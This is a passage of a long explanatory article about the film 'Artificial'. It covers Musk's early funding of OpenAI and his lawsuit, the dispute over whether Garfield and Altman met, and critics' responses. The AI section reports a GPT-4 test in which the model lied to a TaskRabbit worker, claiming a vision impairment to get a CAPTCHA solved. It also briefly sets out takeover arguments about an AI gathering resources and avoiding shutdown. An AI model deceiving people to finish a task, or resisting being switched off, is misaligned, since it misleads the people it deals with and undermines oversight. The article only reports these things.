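Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but in November 2015 Musk told them to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. He also helped to recruit Sutskever, and has said that this ended his friendship with Larry Page, Google's co-founder. The film is therefore right to put him in the recruitment scenes, but "sceptical" is an odd description, since he wanted to announce ten times the amount Altman and Brockman had planned to raise.

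Musk gave OpenAI much less than he had promised. In 2023 he posted that he had donated about $100 million. In his lawsuit the next year he put the figure at more than $44 million, and his lawyers later used about $38 million. The lowest figure is under 4% of the advertised $1 billion, though it still made him the largest early donor. He also paid rent on the office.

Musk gave money to OpenAI as a charitable donation and received no shares, so some accounts of the film are wrong to call him an investor. If he had invested, he would now own a very valuable stake in OpenAI and would have had much less reason to sue.

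### The fight for control

In the summer of 2017 the founders discussed creating a for-profit company to raise more money. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board, and to be chief executive. In September his staff registered a company for the purpose. He told the others that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly as the board grew.

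Brockman and Sutskever did not believe him. On 20 September they sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts", warning that Musk's terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They pointed out that he had helped to start OpenAI because he feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory, might create an AI dictatorship, so it made no sense to let Musk become a dictator himself. ComingSoon's *Elon Musk Is Compared to a Dictator in Luca Guadagnino’s New Movie* suggests that Rich's script made a similar comparison, which would be one of the film's better-documented criticisms of Musk.

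The same email conflicts with the film's portrayal of Sutskever as the last to doubt Altman. In it, six years before the firing, he and Brockman also told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted the chief executive's title so much, and asked whether AGI was really his main motive.

Musk replied within hours, "Guys, I've had enough." He told them to either leave and start a company or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying, because otherwise he was a fool giving free money to a start-up. Altman told Musk that he still supported the nonprofit, and the talks collapsed.

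On 1 February 2018 Musk forwarded an email suggesting that OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla and use the carmaker as its "cash cow". He agreed, writing that this was the only path with any hope of matching Google. The others refused, and he left the board that month.

The merger attempt in the film is real, but the script changes when Musk withdrew his funding. ComingSoon, relying on Puck, says that the script's Musk "pulls his investment when he's rebuffed" over Tesla. The real Musk stopped his regular donations during the 2017 argument over control, before he proposed the merger, and kept paying for office space until 2020. A screenwriter could reasonably combine the two disputes, but doing so makes Musk look pettier, because he seems to be reacting to a failed takeover rather than a long dispute about who should control a dangerous technology.

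When Musk left, OpenAI said that Tesla's growing work on AI could create a conflict of interest. This was true, and Tesla had already hired Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, in June 2017. But the announcement left out the fight over control, which most of the public learned about only years later.

### Did Musk care about the danger?

World of Reel reported that the script's Musk worries more about his malfunctioning driverless Tesla than about runaway AI. If that joke survived into the finished film, it is the least fair part of the portrayal. In 2014 Musk called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" and compared building it to summoning a demon. In January 2015, months before Altman's email, he gave $10 million for research on AI safety. Few other rich people were saying such things then, and many AI researchers thought he was being silly.

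Musk's later conduct is easier to mock. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, though he had registered his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month. He announced xAI publicly in July, and it released its chatbot, Grok, in November, about two weeks before OpenAI's board fired Altman.

Musk says he could not stop the race, so he preferred to take part in it. Altman made the same argument to him in 2015. Both men may be sincere, but the argument is convenient because anyone who fears AI can use it to justify building it.

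### The lawsuit

Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in California state court in February 2024, withdrew the case in June and filed a new one in federal court in August. He alleged that they had persuaded him to fund a charity that would develop AI openly for the public good, then turned it into a business that enriched themselves and Microsoft. He added Microsoft as a defendant that November. By the time of the trial, his main claims were unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, the claim that OpenAI had misused gifts made for a particular purpose.

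In *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, Tabios (2026) put the amount at stake at $150 billion, roughly 4,000 times what Musk had donated. Musk's lawyers reached such sums by treating his donations like a founder's stake in a start-up. Musk said any money should go to OpenAI's nonprofit, and he also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman.

Brockman's private journal helped Musk's case more than any other document. In November 2017, when the founders were assuring Musk that they wanted to keep the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that if they became a company three months later, "then it was a lie". He also wrote that taking the nonprofit from Musk and converting it without him would be "morally bankrupt". Brockman testified at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion. OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had quoted the journal out of context,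 and that Brockman was thinking through Musk's own ultimatum. The founders waited about sixteen months before creating the capped-profit company, but the entries are still uncomfortable ones for a charity's co-founder to have written.

OpenAI also had documents that supported its side. In January 2016 Sutskever emailed Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk replied, "Yup". This exchange badly weakens his complaint that OpenAI betrayed him by keeping its models secret. The 2017 emails show that he did not object to a for-profit company as long as he ran it. According to OpenAI's notes of the talks, he said he needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars. Altman testified about a "hair-raising" conversation in which the others asked what would happen to Musk's control of OpenAI if he died, and Musk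 suggested that it might pass to his children.

Each side's case was therefore partly sound. Musk had grounds to think that Brockman and Altman were less committed to the nonprofit than they told him. But he was poorly placed to defend it, because in 2017 and 2018 he had tried first to turn OpenAI into a company he controlled and then to attach it to Tesla. In February 2025, while the suit was pending, he also led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets, which Altman rejected.

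The jury in Oakland rejected Musk's case on 18 May 2026, finding that he had sued too late. It never ruled on whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise. OpenAI created its capped-profit company in March 2019, more than five years before the federal suit. Musk argued that he understood the full extent of the change only after Microsoft's much larger investment in early 2023. He called the verdict a technicality and said he would appeal.

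He also sued OpenAI in other courts through his companies. On 15 June a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed a suit in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets through a former xAI engineer. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), the judge said xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced the engineer to take them. In another suit, against Apple and OpenAI, Musk's side settled with Apple. In September, AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026) reported that the judge had refused to let OpenAI see the terms.

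### Musk and the 2023 firing

No public evidence shows that Musk took part in the decision to fire Altman. He had left the board more than five years earlier, and neither Sutskever's deposition nor Toner's account describes him as having a role.

Musk did accidentally affect the balance of votes on OpenAI's board. Shivon Zilis, an executive at his company Neuralink and the mother of several of his children, sat on the board until March 2023 and left as he was setting up xAI. She was one of three directors who left that year. Before they left, the board had nine members, so the four who later fired Altman would not have been a majority.

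During the crisis, Musk commented from outside. He posted that he was "very worried", and that Sutskever had "a good moral compass" and would not have acted so drastically unless he thought it necessary. He also shared an anonymous letter, supposedly from former employees, that accused Altman and Brockman of deceit. These posts were plainly useful to him as a competitor, but they did not make him a participant in the coup.

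The film does not appear to suggest that Musk was involved in Altman's firing, and Cheshire's account of the final showdown does not mention him. Neon's marketing is more likely to mislead people. Musk is in the full trailer, and the November synopsis names him just before it mentions a fight over who controls the technology, so someone who had seen only the marketing could easily expect him to be in the boardroom. Nothing the outlets quoted from the teaser ties him to the firing.

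### What Musk thinks of it

Musk does not seem to have commented publicly on "Artificial". Coverage of the trailers and the premiere quotes Altman's reaction but none from Musk. One Mann's Movies guesses that he "absolutely hates it". He may have been more annoyed by Alex Gibney's documentary *Musk*, which Adams says runs for four hours and which reached cinemas in the week of the New York premiere of "Artificial".

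Barinholtz, who plays Musk, told the podcast *Armchair Expert* that he first said he wasn't interested in the role, according to rova's *Ike Barinholtz had initial reservations about playing Elon Musk in Artificial* (2026). Popverse's *The Studio's Ike Barinholtz jokes that Elon Musk might put him* (2025) reported that by the Emmys in September 2025 he had finished most or all of his work on the film and was joking that Musk might put him "in a gulag".

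## Whether Garfield and Altman met during filming

Altman says he once waved at Garfield while a crew was filming "Artificial" outside his house in San Francisco. Garfield says he has never seen Altman in real life. Nobody has published a photograph of the wave or found an independent witness to it. The two accounts conflict less than most of the coverage suggests, because Altman may have waved without Garfield noticing.

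### What they have said

Garfield told Esquire UK in August 2026, before anyone had suggested otherwise, that he had never met Altman, as Hiru News reported.

Altman told his story in the Vanity Fair interview of 5 October. AsiaOne's *Sam Altman found it 'really weird' seeing Andrew Garfield portray him* (2026) has the longest version. Altman said he had ignored notices on his street about filming. One morning he was walking down the street to get coffee when he saw cameras and "a guy dressed exactly like me with my same backpack". The man's walk was so familiar that Altman felt he was in a "weird glitch of the simulation", until he realised what was happening. "We waved and went on," he said.

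He did not claim that they spoke. *Andrew Garfield Never Waved at Sam Altman* (Donaldson, 2026) also quotes him as saying, "I waved at him that one time and that was it."

At the question-and-answer session after the New York premiere the same day, someone asked Garfield about the encounter. *Andrew Garfield Disputes Sam Altman's Claim That They Met While Filming 'Artificial'* (Stern, 2026) quotes his reply: "If that happened, I must have blacked out." He confirmed that the crew had filmed outside the house but said, "We didn't see him at all that day we were shooting."

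Garfield gave GQ a fuller answer, which Welch reported on 4 November. He said he had replayed Altman's interview a few times because it confused him so much. He remembered the shoot as "an eerie day". Somebody had told the crew that Altman was out, and Garfield thought he had seen one security guard. He suggested that Altman "maybe mistook someone else for me", and added that he had no idea.

OpenAI did not back down. A representative told GQ that Altman had been at home during the filming and had waved at Garfield.

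Vanity Fair published another interview on 19 November, the day after the full trailer came out. The A.V. Club's *Andrew Garfield and Sam Altman can't agree on whether they've met* quotes Garfield as saying he had been "*really* looking out for him" that day, checking the tinted windows of passing cars and the windows of the house. "No, I didn't see him," he said. "I wish I had."

Barbaro was more suspicious and questioned whether Altman had been there at all. She said his story "feels textbook to me", which The A.V. Club took as a reference to his reputation for deceiving people. But she conceded that "we don't know if that's true", and in the published remarks she does not claim to have been on the street that day. She is also not neutral, since KTVU's *Andrew Garfield, other celebrities, seen filming movie in SF* described her as Garfield's girlfriend.

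### What they agree on

The filming outside Altman's house certainly took place. KTVU, a local television station, reported that Garfield was on Lombard Street, right outside the house, on Wednesday. SFist's *People Are Spotting That OpenAI Movie Being Shot* (2025), published on Thursday 31 July, includes a bystander's footage of him on the same street, so the Wednesday was almost certainly 30 July 2025. People saw Guadagnino filming in Dolores Park that afternoon, so he could have filmed on Lombard Street in the morning, when Altman says he saw the cameras.

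| Question | Altman and OpenAI | Garfield |
|---|---|---|
| Did a crew film outside the house? | Yes | Yes |
| Was Altman at home? | Yes | Somebody told the crew he was out |
| Whom did Altman see? | Garfield | Possibly someone else |
| Did Altman wave? | Yes | Garfield did not see him |
| Did Garfield wave? | Yes, in Altman's first version | No |
| Did they speak? | No | No |

"We waved" means that Garfield waved too, which he flatly denies. "I waved at him" could be true even if Garfield was looking the other way, and OpenAI's later statement also mentions only Altman's wave. If Altman assumed that Garfield had waved back, or embellished the story slightly, both men could be honest about everything else.

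Garfield and Altman could both be honest even about whether Altman was at home. Garfield was repeating what somebody had told the crew, and he did not say who. If it was one of Altman's guards, the guard had a good reason to tell strangers on the street that Altman was out, whether or not it was true.

### Did Garfield just miss him?

Garfield could easily have missed Altman on the pavement. A neighbour, Sam White, told KTVU that he watched from a block away for about an hour as the crew shot one scene repeatedly from different angles, while security staff kept people back. If they also kept Altman back, he may have waved from too far away for Garfield to recognise him. Garfield was performing for much of that time, and between takes he was apparently looking for Altman behind glass, in a car or at a window, so he might not have noticed a man out on foot to buy coffee.

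The main difficulty with Altman's account is that Garfield wasn't alone. He says "we" didn't see Altman, and a crew working outside Altman's front door, on a film about him, would probably have recognised him. Onlookers with phones would also have wanted to film Altman meeting the actor playing him. Yet the reports from the time by SFist, KTVU and Pinkvilla do not mention Altman turning up, and White described only Garfield. This evidence against his account is modest, because bystanders come and go and a wave lasts only a second or two.

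One remark from 2025 is weak evidence to the contrary. Pinkvilla quoted an anonymous internet user who had asked some of the crew whether Altman knew about the filming and said the answer was basically "he does now". That could mean Altman had just walked past, but it could equally mean that his guards had phoned him or that a crew member was joking. The published remark is also third-hand.

### Did Altman see someone else?

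The Express Tribune's *Andrew Garfield denies meeting Sam Altman during 'Artificial' filming despite CEO's claims* (2026) reports that Garfield denied having a body double, and Donaldson says Garfield had no stand-in that day either. Film crews often use a stand-in to take an actor's place while technicians set up the lights and cameras, and one of roughly Garfield's build, with a backpack, would be the obvious person to mistake for him.

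That makes his own theory doubtful, because if he had no double, it is hard to see who else would have been dressed as Altman in front of the cameras. A crew member with a backpack might pass for Altman at a glance, but Altman says he recognised the walk, and crew members don't normally imitate the main character. Garfield did imitate the walk. The bystander who posted the Lombard Street footage wrote that he had "nailed the Sam Altman walk", and White noticed Altman's mannerisms from a block away. So if Altman did see a man who walked like him, the man was very probably Garfield.

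The clothing matches Altman's account less well. Pinkvilla described footage of Garfield on the phone outside the house in grey slacks and a blazer, but did not mention a backpack. Garfield may have worn one for another shot, since his character carries a large one in the teaser. Altman could also have remembered the backpack from the teaser.

### Memory and invention

Altman told the story about fourteen months after the shoot. By then, he could have learned nearly every detail of it without seeing the filming. Clips circulating online showed the walk, the teaser showed the backpack, and the notices went to the whole street. Film SF, the city's film commission, tells productions how to distribute such notices to residents and businesses, and White received a flyer.

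People sometimes remember seeing in person what they saw on a screen. Altman might have watched a clip of Garfield outside his own front door and later come to believe that he had been standing there. This would explain how he could be sincere but wrong, though there is no direct evidence for it. A false memory of the wave alone would also be easier to explain than one of the whole morning. Altman could have seen the filming, as he says, and misremembered only how Garfield responded.

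Garfield could also be misremembering. The A.V. Club said nobody would blame him for being hazy about such a quick shoot. But only his first answer, the joke about blacking out, left even a little room for doubt. He also remembers trying to spot Altman, and someone who had spent the day hoping to see a particular person would probably remember succeeding. His August statement to Esquire UK is weaker evidence than it seems, since few people would count a wave across a street as meeting someone.

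It would have been strange for Altman to invent the story, because a film crew and his own security staff were there and could contradict him, and all he stood to gain was an anecdote. Still, he could have made it up, and it is a charming story that makes him look relaxed about a film that attacks him. OpenAI's confirmation adds little evidence, because its representative may only have asked Altman and passed on his answer.

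Garfield also has an interest in the dispute. He is promoting a film in which Altman misleads people, and a public disagreement over whether the real Altman told the truth is good publicity for it. Nothing suggests that Garfield is lying either, and he raised the possibility that Altman had made an innocent mistake.

A wave that Garfield missed is the most likely explanation, but only by a small margin. It requires only that Altman exaggerated or misread one gesture, and that Garfield and the people around him did not notice one pedestrian. A false memory is the next most likely. Deliberate invention has the least support, because the only argument for it is Altman's reputation.

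### "Straight up lied"

Some coverage turned Garfield's puzzlement into an accusation. For example, the headline of Landymore (2026) is *Andrew Garfield Says Sam Altman Straight Up Lied About Meeting Him*, but Garfield did not say that in any of the published quotations. The article leaves out his suggestion that Altman had mistaken someone else for him, and concludes that "someone is clearly lying here". That doesn't follow, since Altman and Garfield could disagree about the wave without either of them lying.

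Donaldson did quote the suggestion, in a column that opens by calling Altman "such a loser". Donaldson writes that Altman either lied or mistook a man with a backpack for Garfield, and does not consider that he might have seen Garfield. Stern was more careful, and wrote that Garfield did not remember the wave and was disputing one detail of Altman's story.

The dispute lasted more than six weeks, when one this small would normally last a day, because several former colleagues had already accused Altman of lying. Landymore made the connection directly, citing The New Yorker's investigation and reasoning that a man who would deceive his board would readily tell a small lie about an actor. Barbaro's use of the word "textbook" suggests that she had a similar thought.

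Altman's record is a fair reason to want corroboration, but it can't show what happened on Lombard Street. The best-documented accusations against him concern statements that would have helped him, such as one about a fellow director that could have pushed Toner off the board. A story about a wave offered no comparable benefit. Likewise, a video of the wave would not make Toner's account of the boardroom any less credible.

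The story is also much easier to follow than the others. Readers need no background to have an opinion about a wave, but to judge whether Altman misled the board about a safety review, they have to know what the review was for and who had approved what. The story also lasted because Garfield was giving interviews before the Christmas release, and reporters could ask him about it each time.

### What could settle it

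The city's permit for the Lombard Street shoot should show which days the crew had booked, because Film SF's *Get a permit to film in San Francisco* tells productions to apply at least five business days ahead and to pay for each day they film or park. Garfield mentions only one day of shooting there. If the permit covered two, Altman might have walked past on the other day, perhaps during a rehearsal or a camera test with someone else in costume.

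The production's own records would be more useful. A call sheet, the crew's schedule for the day, normally lists the actors and any stand-ins and when they are due. Costume departments photograph what actors wear to keep it consistent between shots, and these photos would show whether Garfield had a backpack that morning. The unused footage might have caught Altman in the background.

The best evidence would be security footage from Altman's house, if it still exists. The house has guards, so it very probably has cameras facing the street, and a recording from that morning could show him leaving for coffee and what he did when he reached the crew. But many home systems delete footage within weeks, and he had no reason in July 2025 to think he would need it. His diary or travel records could at least show whether he was in San Francisco. Neither he nor the film-makers have published any such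 footage or records.

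## The film's warning about AI and the critics' verdict

Most critics who saw "Artificial" at the New York and London film festivals liked it, and several found it frightening. They generally found the characters more frightening than the machines. Sutskever, Hinton and Zeke, the character played by Jason Schwartzman, argue about AI, but the real Sutskever and Hinton have said darker things about it than their characters say in Rich's script.

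### Building Pinocchio

The film's Sutskever is certain that AI can make the world better and frustrated that everyone tells him he is wasting his time. According to Bautista (2026) in *Reviews*, Sutskever and Hinton hope to build a kind of Pinocchio, a puppet that people control at first but that can try to become a real boy by being honest, good and useful. Researchers at Anthropic similarly proposed in 2021 that an AI assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless.

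These rules can conflict, because an AI that tries hard to be useful may lie to complete a task, as ChatGPT does in the film. Sutskever feels he has to warn the public, and his colleagues fear a panic, but none follows.

The scene is probably based on a test of GPT-4 that OpenAI described in its technical report in March 2023. The model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get it solved. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it was not and that it had a vision impairment. The testers had set up the situation and helped with parts of it, but they hadn't told the model to lie. This is the film's best evidence that the technology itself is a problem, since Altman's personality had nothing to do with the lie.

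As Sutskever grows more worried, he burns an effigy at a company retreat to persuade the staff to build AI that helps humanity, but chants of "Feel the AGI!" drown him out. The real Sutskever both burned the effigy and led the chant, so the film-makers kept his fear of AI but transferred his enthusiasm for it to Altman.

Hinton, the cautious teacher, turns down a larger offer from the Chinese search company Baidu because he fears Baidu would use his research for weapons. One Mann's Movies describes a meeting at Google in November 2014 where Sutskever suggests they could develop AGI within 30 or 40 years. Hinton calls this "dangerous nonsense" and says AGI is at least 100 years away.

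That makes the film's Hinton an odd spokesman for caution, since there would be little hurry to make AGI safe if it were a century away. He is right that the technology is dangerous but badly wrong about how long people have to prepare. Sutskever is right about the timing but underestimates the danger.

### The real Hinton

The real Hinton was less careful and more pessimistic in those years. In 2015 he told The New Yorker that he expected such machines "no sooner than 2070" and that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. Asked why he carried on with his research, he admitted that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet", an answer that would help a film explain how decent people came to build something they feared.

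The Baidu scene is closer to the truth. Hinton, Sutskever and Krizhevsky auctioned their small company in December 2012, and Baidu was one of the bidders. Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million so they could join Google, though he could probably have got more. Accounts of the auction usually say he wanted the right place for the research. But he had moved from the United States to Canada in the 1980s partly to avoid military funding, so the film's explanation is at least consistent with his views.

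Hinton changed his mind about timing in 2023 and left Google that May to speak freely about the dangers. In December 2024 he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within three decades at 10% to 20%. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control, according to Forbes Australia. He is now far more alarmed than his character is at the Google meeting in the film.

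| Speaker | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton in the film | November 2014 | AGI at least 100 years away |
| Sutskever in the film | November 2014 | AGI within 30 or 40 years |
| Real Hinton | 2015 | No sooner than 2070 |
| Real Hinton | May 2023 | 5 to 20 years |
| Real Sutskever | July 2023 | Superintelligence possible this decade |
| Real Sutskever | November 2025 | 5 to 20 years |

These forecasts aren't all about the same thing, since superintelligence usually means AI much cleverer than people, and AGI doesn't require that. Even so, the film doubles the real Hinton's estimate, which makes Sutskever look more like a lone visionary.

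Hinton would probably agree with the film-makers about Altman. On the day he won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, he said he was "particularly proud" that one of his students had fired Altman, whom he considered much less concerned with safety than with profits. But Hinton was not on the board, and both the lawyers who investigated the firing and the directors gave a different reason for it.

### The real Sutskever

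The film's Sutskever starts out hopeful and becomes afraid, but the real Sutskever was already both years before the firing. In the 2019 documentary *iHuman*, he predicted that AI would solve unemployment, disease and poverty, but also that it could create "infinitely stable dictatorships". He did not expect advanced AI to hate people, but compared how it would treat them to how people treat animals. People may be fond of animals, he said, but don't ask their permission before building a motorway.

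In July 2023, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike wrote that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. They were announcing the OpenAI team that was supposed to prevent this. After leaving the company, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which aims to build superintelligence safely. He evidently still thinks the benefits are worth pursuing and that he can be trusted to pursue them.

If Sutskever understood the danger in 2019 and kept building, he is harder to explain, and much harder to admire, than if he noticed it late. In *We saw ‘Artificial’ before everyone else*, Bogen (2026) calls the film's Sutskever the "beating heart" of a cold, sinister film and sees him trying almost alone to stop his dream from becoming a nightmare. That role would fit him less easily if he had described the nightmare himself four years earlier.

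### Who is Zeke?

Rich instead gives the darkest predictions to Zeke, a small part played by Schwartzman. In a long speech, Zeke warns Sutskever what could happen if AI gets out of control. Bautista calls Zeke a disillusioned PhD, and Ruimy calls him a "disgruntled tech innovator". Deadline, which Dellinger quotes, compared him to a hippie and thought Schwartzman was terrific.

He describes two worst cases. In one, governments and corporations use AI to control everybody else. In the other, AI becomes humanity's master and, as in *The Matrix*, keeps people as a source of energy for its own growth. The real Sutskever raised both fears in *iHuman*, but he didn't say that AI would use people for energy.

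Reducing one of these dangers can increase the other. Letting only a few careful organisations build AI might reduce the risk that it escapes human control, but it would give those organisations enormous power, which Zeke also fears. OpenAI's founders faced the same problem in 2015, when they set up a new laboratory partly because they did not trust Google to be the only one.

The *Matrix* scenario is the weakest part of his case. People would be a poor source of power because they consume more energy in food than a machine could recover from them, and a clever machine would build a power station instead. Researchers who fear a takeover usually argue that an AI pursuing almost any goal would find it useful to gather resources and avoid being switched off, and that people might be in the way. This argument is harder to convey in a monologue, but it doesn't assume the AI is malicious.

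Zeke is probably invented. Nothing published links him to a particular person, and his warnings are common among AI safety researchers, so Rich did not need to take them from any one person. The name may be a small joke, since Zeke is short for Ezekiel, the biblical prophet whom God appoints as a watchman to warn people of approaching danger.

One real person has a similar role in Rich's life. In *I'm a Screenwriter. These AI Jokes Give Me Nightmares*, an essay TIME published in August 2023, Rich wrote that a childhood friend called Dan worked as a scientist at OpenAI and had shown him AI programs far more powerful than ChatGPT. Cheshire reports that Rich said at the New York premiere that he had worried about AI ever since a childhood friend warned him of its dangers. This friend is presumably Dan. Dan was working at OpenAI, while the film's Zeke has lost faith in the whole business, so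 the friendship is weak evidence that Zeke is based on him. It is better evidence that Rich's concern was genuine and began before the boardroom crisis that became the film's plot.

### What does the film blame?

Critics mostly thought the film blames people. Bogen says it treats AI as an extension of ambition, without the hesitation and compassion. Magidson (2026), in *NYFF Film Review*, blames "irresponsibility" in the headline, and Ryan promises readers "the guy who did it". Cheshire does not consider the film an indictment of the industry, but he thinks it makes a strong case that personality, ego and conflicting aims shape how AI enters the world. He writes that the film predicts "neither utopia nor dystopia".

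The film-makers are right that Altman, Musk and a handful of others made decisions that affected everyone, and that their characters influenced those decisions. But if the trouble were mainly Altman's character, it should have eased when people who distrusted him went elsewhere. Amodei co-founded Anthropic, Musk started xAI and Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence. All three said they were worried about safety, and all three companies became competitors to OpenAI.

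Yorke comes closer to blaming competition, describing OpenAI's team as racing against "the invisible fist of the free market". Competition explains why good intentions achieved so little. A company that stops to test its product may lose to one that doesn't, so even cautious people hurry. Google, for example, had built impressive chatbots before ChatGPT but was reluctant to release them. Within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, it was rushing to catch up.

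But that example also shows that the race doesn't explain everything. Google's managers had held back for a while, and OpenAI's chose to go first. Blaming the race alone understates the managers' responsibility and leaves out governments, which could make rules for all the companies at once.

The film pays the least attention to the technology. Ruimy reported that AI was "more in the background" at the April screening, and The A.V. Club found in October that the science was still secondary to the human drama. Yorke thinks AI matters as little to the film as Facebook does to *The Social Network*. This is a real gap, because GPT-4 would have produced the same lie whoever ran the company, and a kinder chief executive would not have known how to guarantee that the next model would be honest.

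The film also has little to do with how most people experience AI. One Mann's Movies says its writer, who had not programmed for 30 years, used ChatGPT to write software that listens for a rat and plays a recording telling it to "bugger off". Ryan is fairly certain that OpenAI is the reason he no longer has a full-time job. Both men describe a product that works, and its usefulness explains the rush to build it at least as well as Altman's charm does.

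The film still explains the danger of AI mainly through people's character, with the race to build it as the setting. Sutskever keeps this from being naive, because he means well and builds AI anyway. Gohil found it most worrying that the experts, who understand the technology better than anyone, have completely different views of the risk, and wondered who should have the final say, a question that removing one bad man would not settle.

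When Altman discussed the film in October, he talked about his mannerisms and his bunker but did not answer its argument about AI. Cheshire connected that argument to a warning by Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic. About a month before the premiere, Coxon said the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives sound calmer in public than in private. Coxon was not talking about the film, but if he is right, many people in the industry resemble the Altman of the full trailer, who is relaxed in company and has a bunker at home.

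### From the test screening to the festivals

After the private screening in April, Ruimy described early reactions as "mixed-to-positive", with most of the praise going to the actors and Damon Albarn's score. Viewers found that the script was full of insider talk and did not always explain the technology. The finished film runs 2 hours 20 minutes, at most about ten minutes shorter than the cut they saw, although Guadagnino may have made many other changes.

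Neon showed the finished film at the New York Film Festival on 5 October. The festival used to hold few world premieres, but in 2025 the distributor A24 launched *Marty Supreme* there, and the film took nearly $200 million and earned an Oscar nomination for best picture. In 2026 the festival held seven world premieres.

Rotten Tomatoes' *Artificial (2026)* gave the film 92% on 6 October, based on 12 reviews. The score is the share of critics who recommend a film, not how much they like it, so 11 of the 12 reviews were favourable. One more unfavourable review would have lowered it to 85%. The score shows only that the film was well received on its first night, because it predates reviews from ScreenAnarchy and the London critics. There was no audience score because nobody had yet bought a ticket.

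Individual critics' marks are more informative. Bautista raved about the film, giving it five out of five. Three others gave it good but lower marks, with four out of five each from One Mann's Movies and Nicolas Rapold of the Financial Times, and a B from The A.V. Club.

### The case for it

TIME's critic, Zacharek (2026), loved the film, calling it "despairing, but also exhilarating" in *'Artificial' Is a Hugely Entertaining Movie About Despair for the Future*. Favourable reviews often describe that combination. Cheshire told a friend it was "Brilliant. And scary", and considered it arguably Guadagnino's best work. Rapold thought the urgency of the story and the strange power of the lead performances made it "compulsive viewing".

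Adams sees a horror film dressed in the baggy shorts and hoodies of a 2000s teen comedy, and says that if you squint it is just *Superbad*. On this reading, the mixture works because the overgrown boys in the jokes are also in charge, which makes the style part of the warning. Gohil was similarly uncomfortable laughing at petty arguments between people who make such serious decisions.

Dellinger quotes The Hollywood Reporter's critic as saying that Borisov's "brainy, tender, deeply contemplative" performance gave humanity to a story that might otherwise have "curdled into sourness and despair". Critics also admired Garfield and, with more reservations, Barinholtz.

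Several critics liked how easy the film is to follow. Cheshire admits the jargon may sometimes overwhelm people but thinks newcomers will be swept along, and One Mann's Movies calls it about the most accessible film Guadagnino has made. This matters because the people who need the film's warning are those who don't already follow AI news.

### The case against it

Olga Artemyeva of ScreenAnarchy wrote the most thorough attack. She expected the film to win almost universal praise simply because nearly everyone agrees that its target could destroy humanity. She thought this would distract people from the film's faults, many of which it shares with *After the Hunt*.

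Her main objection is that the film undermines its own argument. Rich and Guadagnino trace the danger of AI to the moral failures of the people who made it, so those people need to be convincing, but she found "so very few genuine human interactions" in the film. She thinks Sutskever's only trait is his concentration on whatever is in front of him, and that supposedly clever people act stupidly to make the message clearer. She also finds that Guadagnino's direction overwhelms the story.

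The Hollywood Reporter's critic saw depth in the performance that Artemyeva thought the script had wasted. Their disagreement is partly a matter of taste, but the documents support Artemyeva's complaint that the film simplifies things. The film-makers left out several of the real Sutskever's best traits.

Other critics had milder complaints, some of which conflicted. Gohil thought the first half took too long to get going but praised the tension later on. One Mann's Movies loved the first half and thought less of the second, calling the film "a game of two halves". Yorke, who admired the film, was tired of stories about dangerous men and had seen the scene of a prodigy correcting his professor's board "one too many times".

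Duffy (2026), in *Film Review*, called "Artificial" a powerful Oscar contender that "leaves a sour taste behind". Guadagnino may have wanted that effect, but it could hurt the film commercially, since Neon is releasing it on Christmas Day.

On balance, the reviews suggest that the film is good but its argument is simplified. The praise is broad, and even Artemyeva thought Garfield turned Altman into a convincing person. The critics who liked the film best mostly praised its energy, jokes and actors, and few claimed to have learned much about AI.

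### The two Facebook films

Comparisons with *The Social Network* began before *Artificial* had a trailer, and *'Artificial' Reviews Are In* (Stern, 2026) put them in its headline two days after the premiere. Both films follow young men who start a technology company and fall out over it. World of Reel compared Sutskever to Eduardo Saverin, who was played in the 2010 film by Garfield, the actor who plays the betrayer in *Artificial*.

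The parallel between Saverin and Sutskever is close but not exact. Saverin was a business partner who lost most of his shares, while Sutskever was a director who had power and used it badly when he voted to fire his chief executive. The stakes also differ. Ryan points out that *The Social Network* presents Facebook as a way for people to connect, whereas *Artificial* is about a technology that could make them all obsolete.

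In *The Social Reckoning*, Aaron Sorkin's official sequel to *The Social Network*, Jeremy Strong plays Zuckerberg during the 2021 leak of Facebook's internal documents. Inverse considered *Artificial* the truer successor because its trailer follows a company's rise, while Sorkin's new film begins with Zuckerberg already at the top. Dellinger reached much the same conclusion from the first reviews.

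Artemyeva disagreed. She thought Rich and Guadagnino were aiming for *The Social Network* but ended up closer to Sorkin's *The Social Reckoning*, although their film is less messy. In her view, righteous anger at careless corporations drives both their film and Sorkin's, and both rely on ideas where they should rely on characters. The only definite fact she remembered about the heroine of *The Social Reckoning* was that the character can't eat gluten.

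Yorke found that *The Social Reckoning* hints that a billionaire might still face justice, while *Artificial* offers no such hope. The real events explain much of this difference. Frances Haugen, who leaked the Facebook documents, gave them to a newspaper and to regulators and then testified to Congress. Sutskever sent his evidence to three directors in a disappearing email, and the public did not see it until long after Altman had won.
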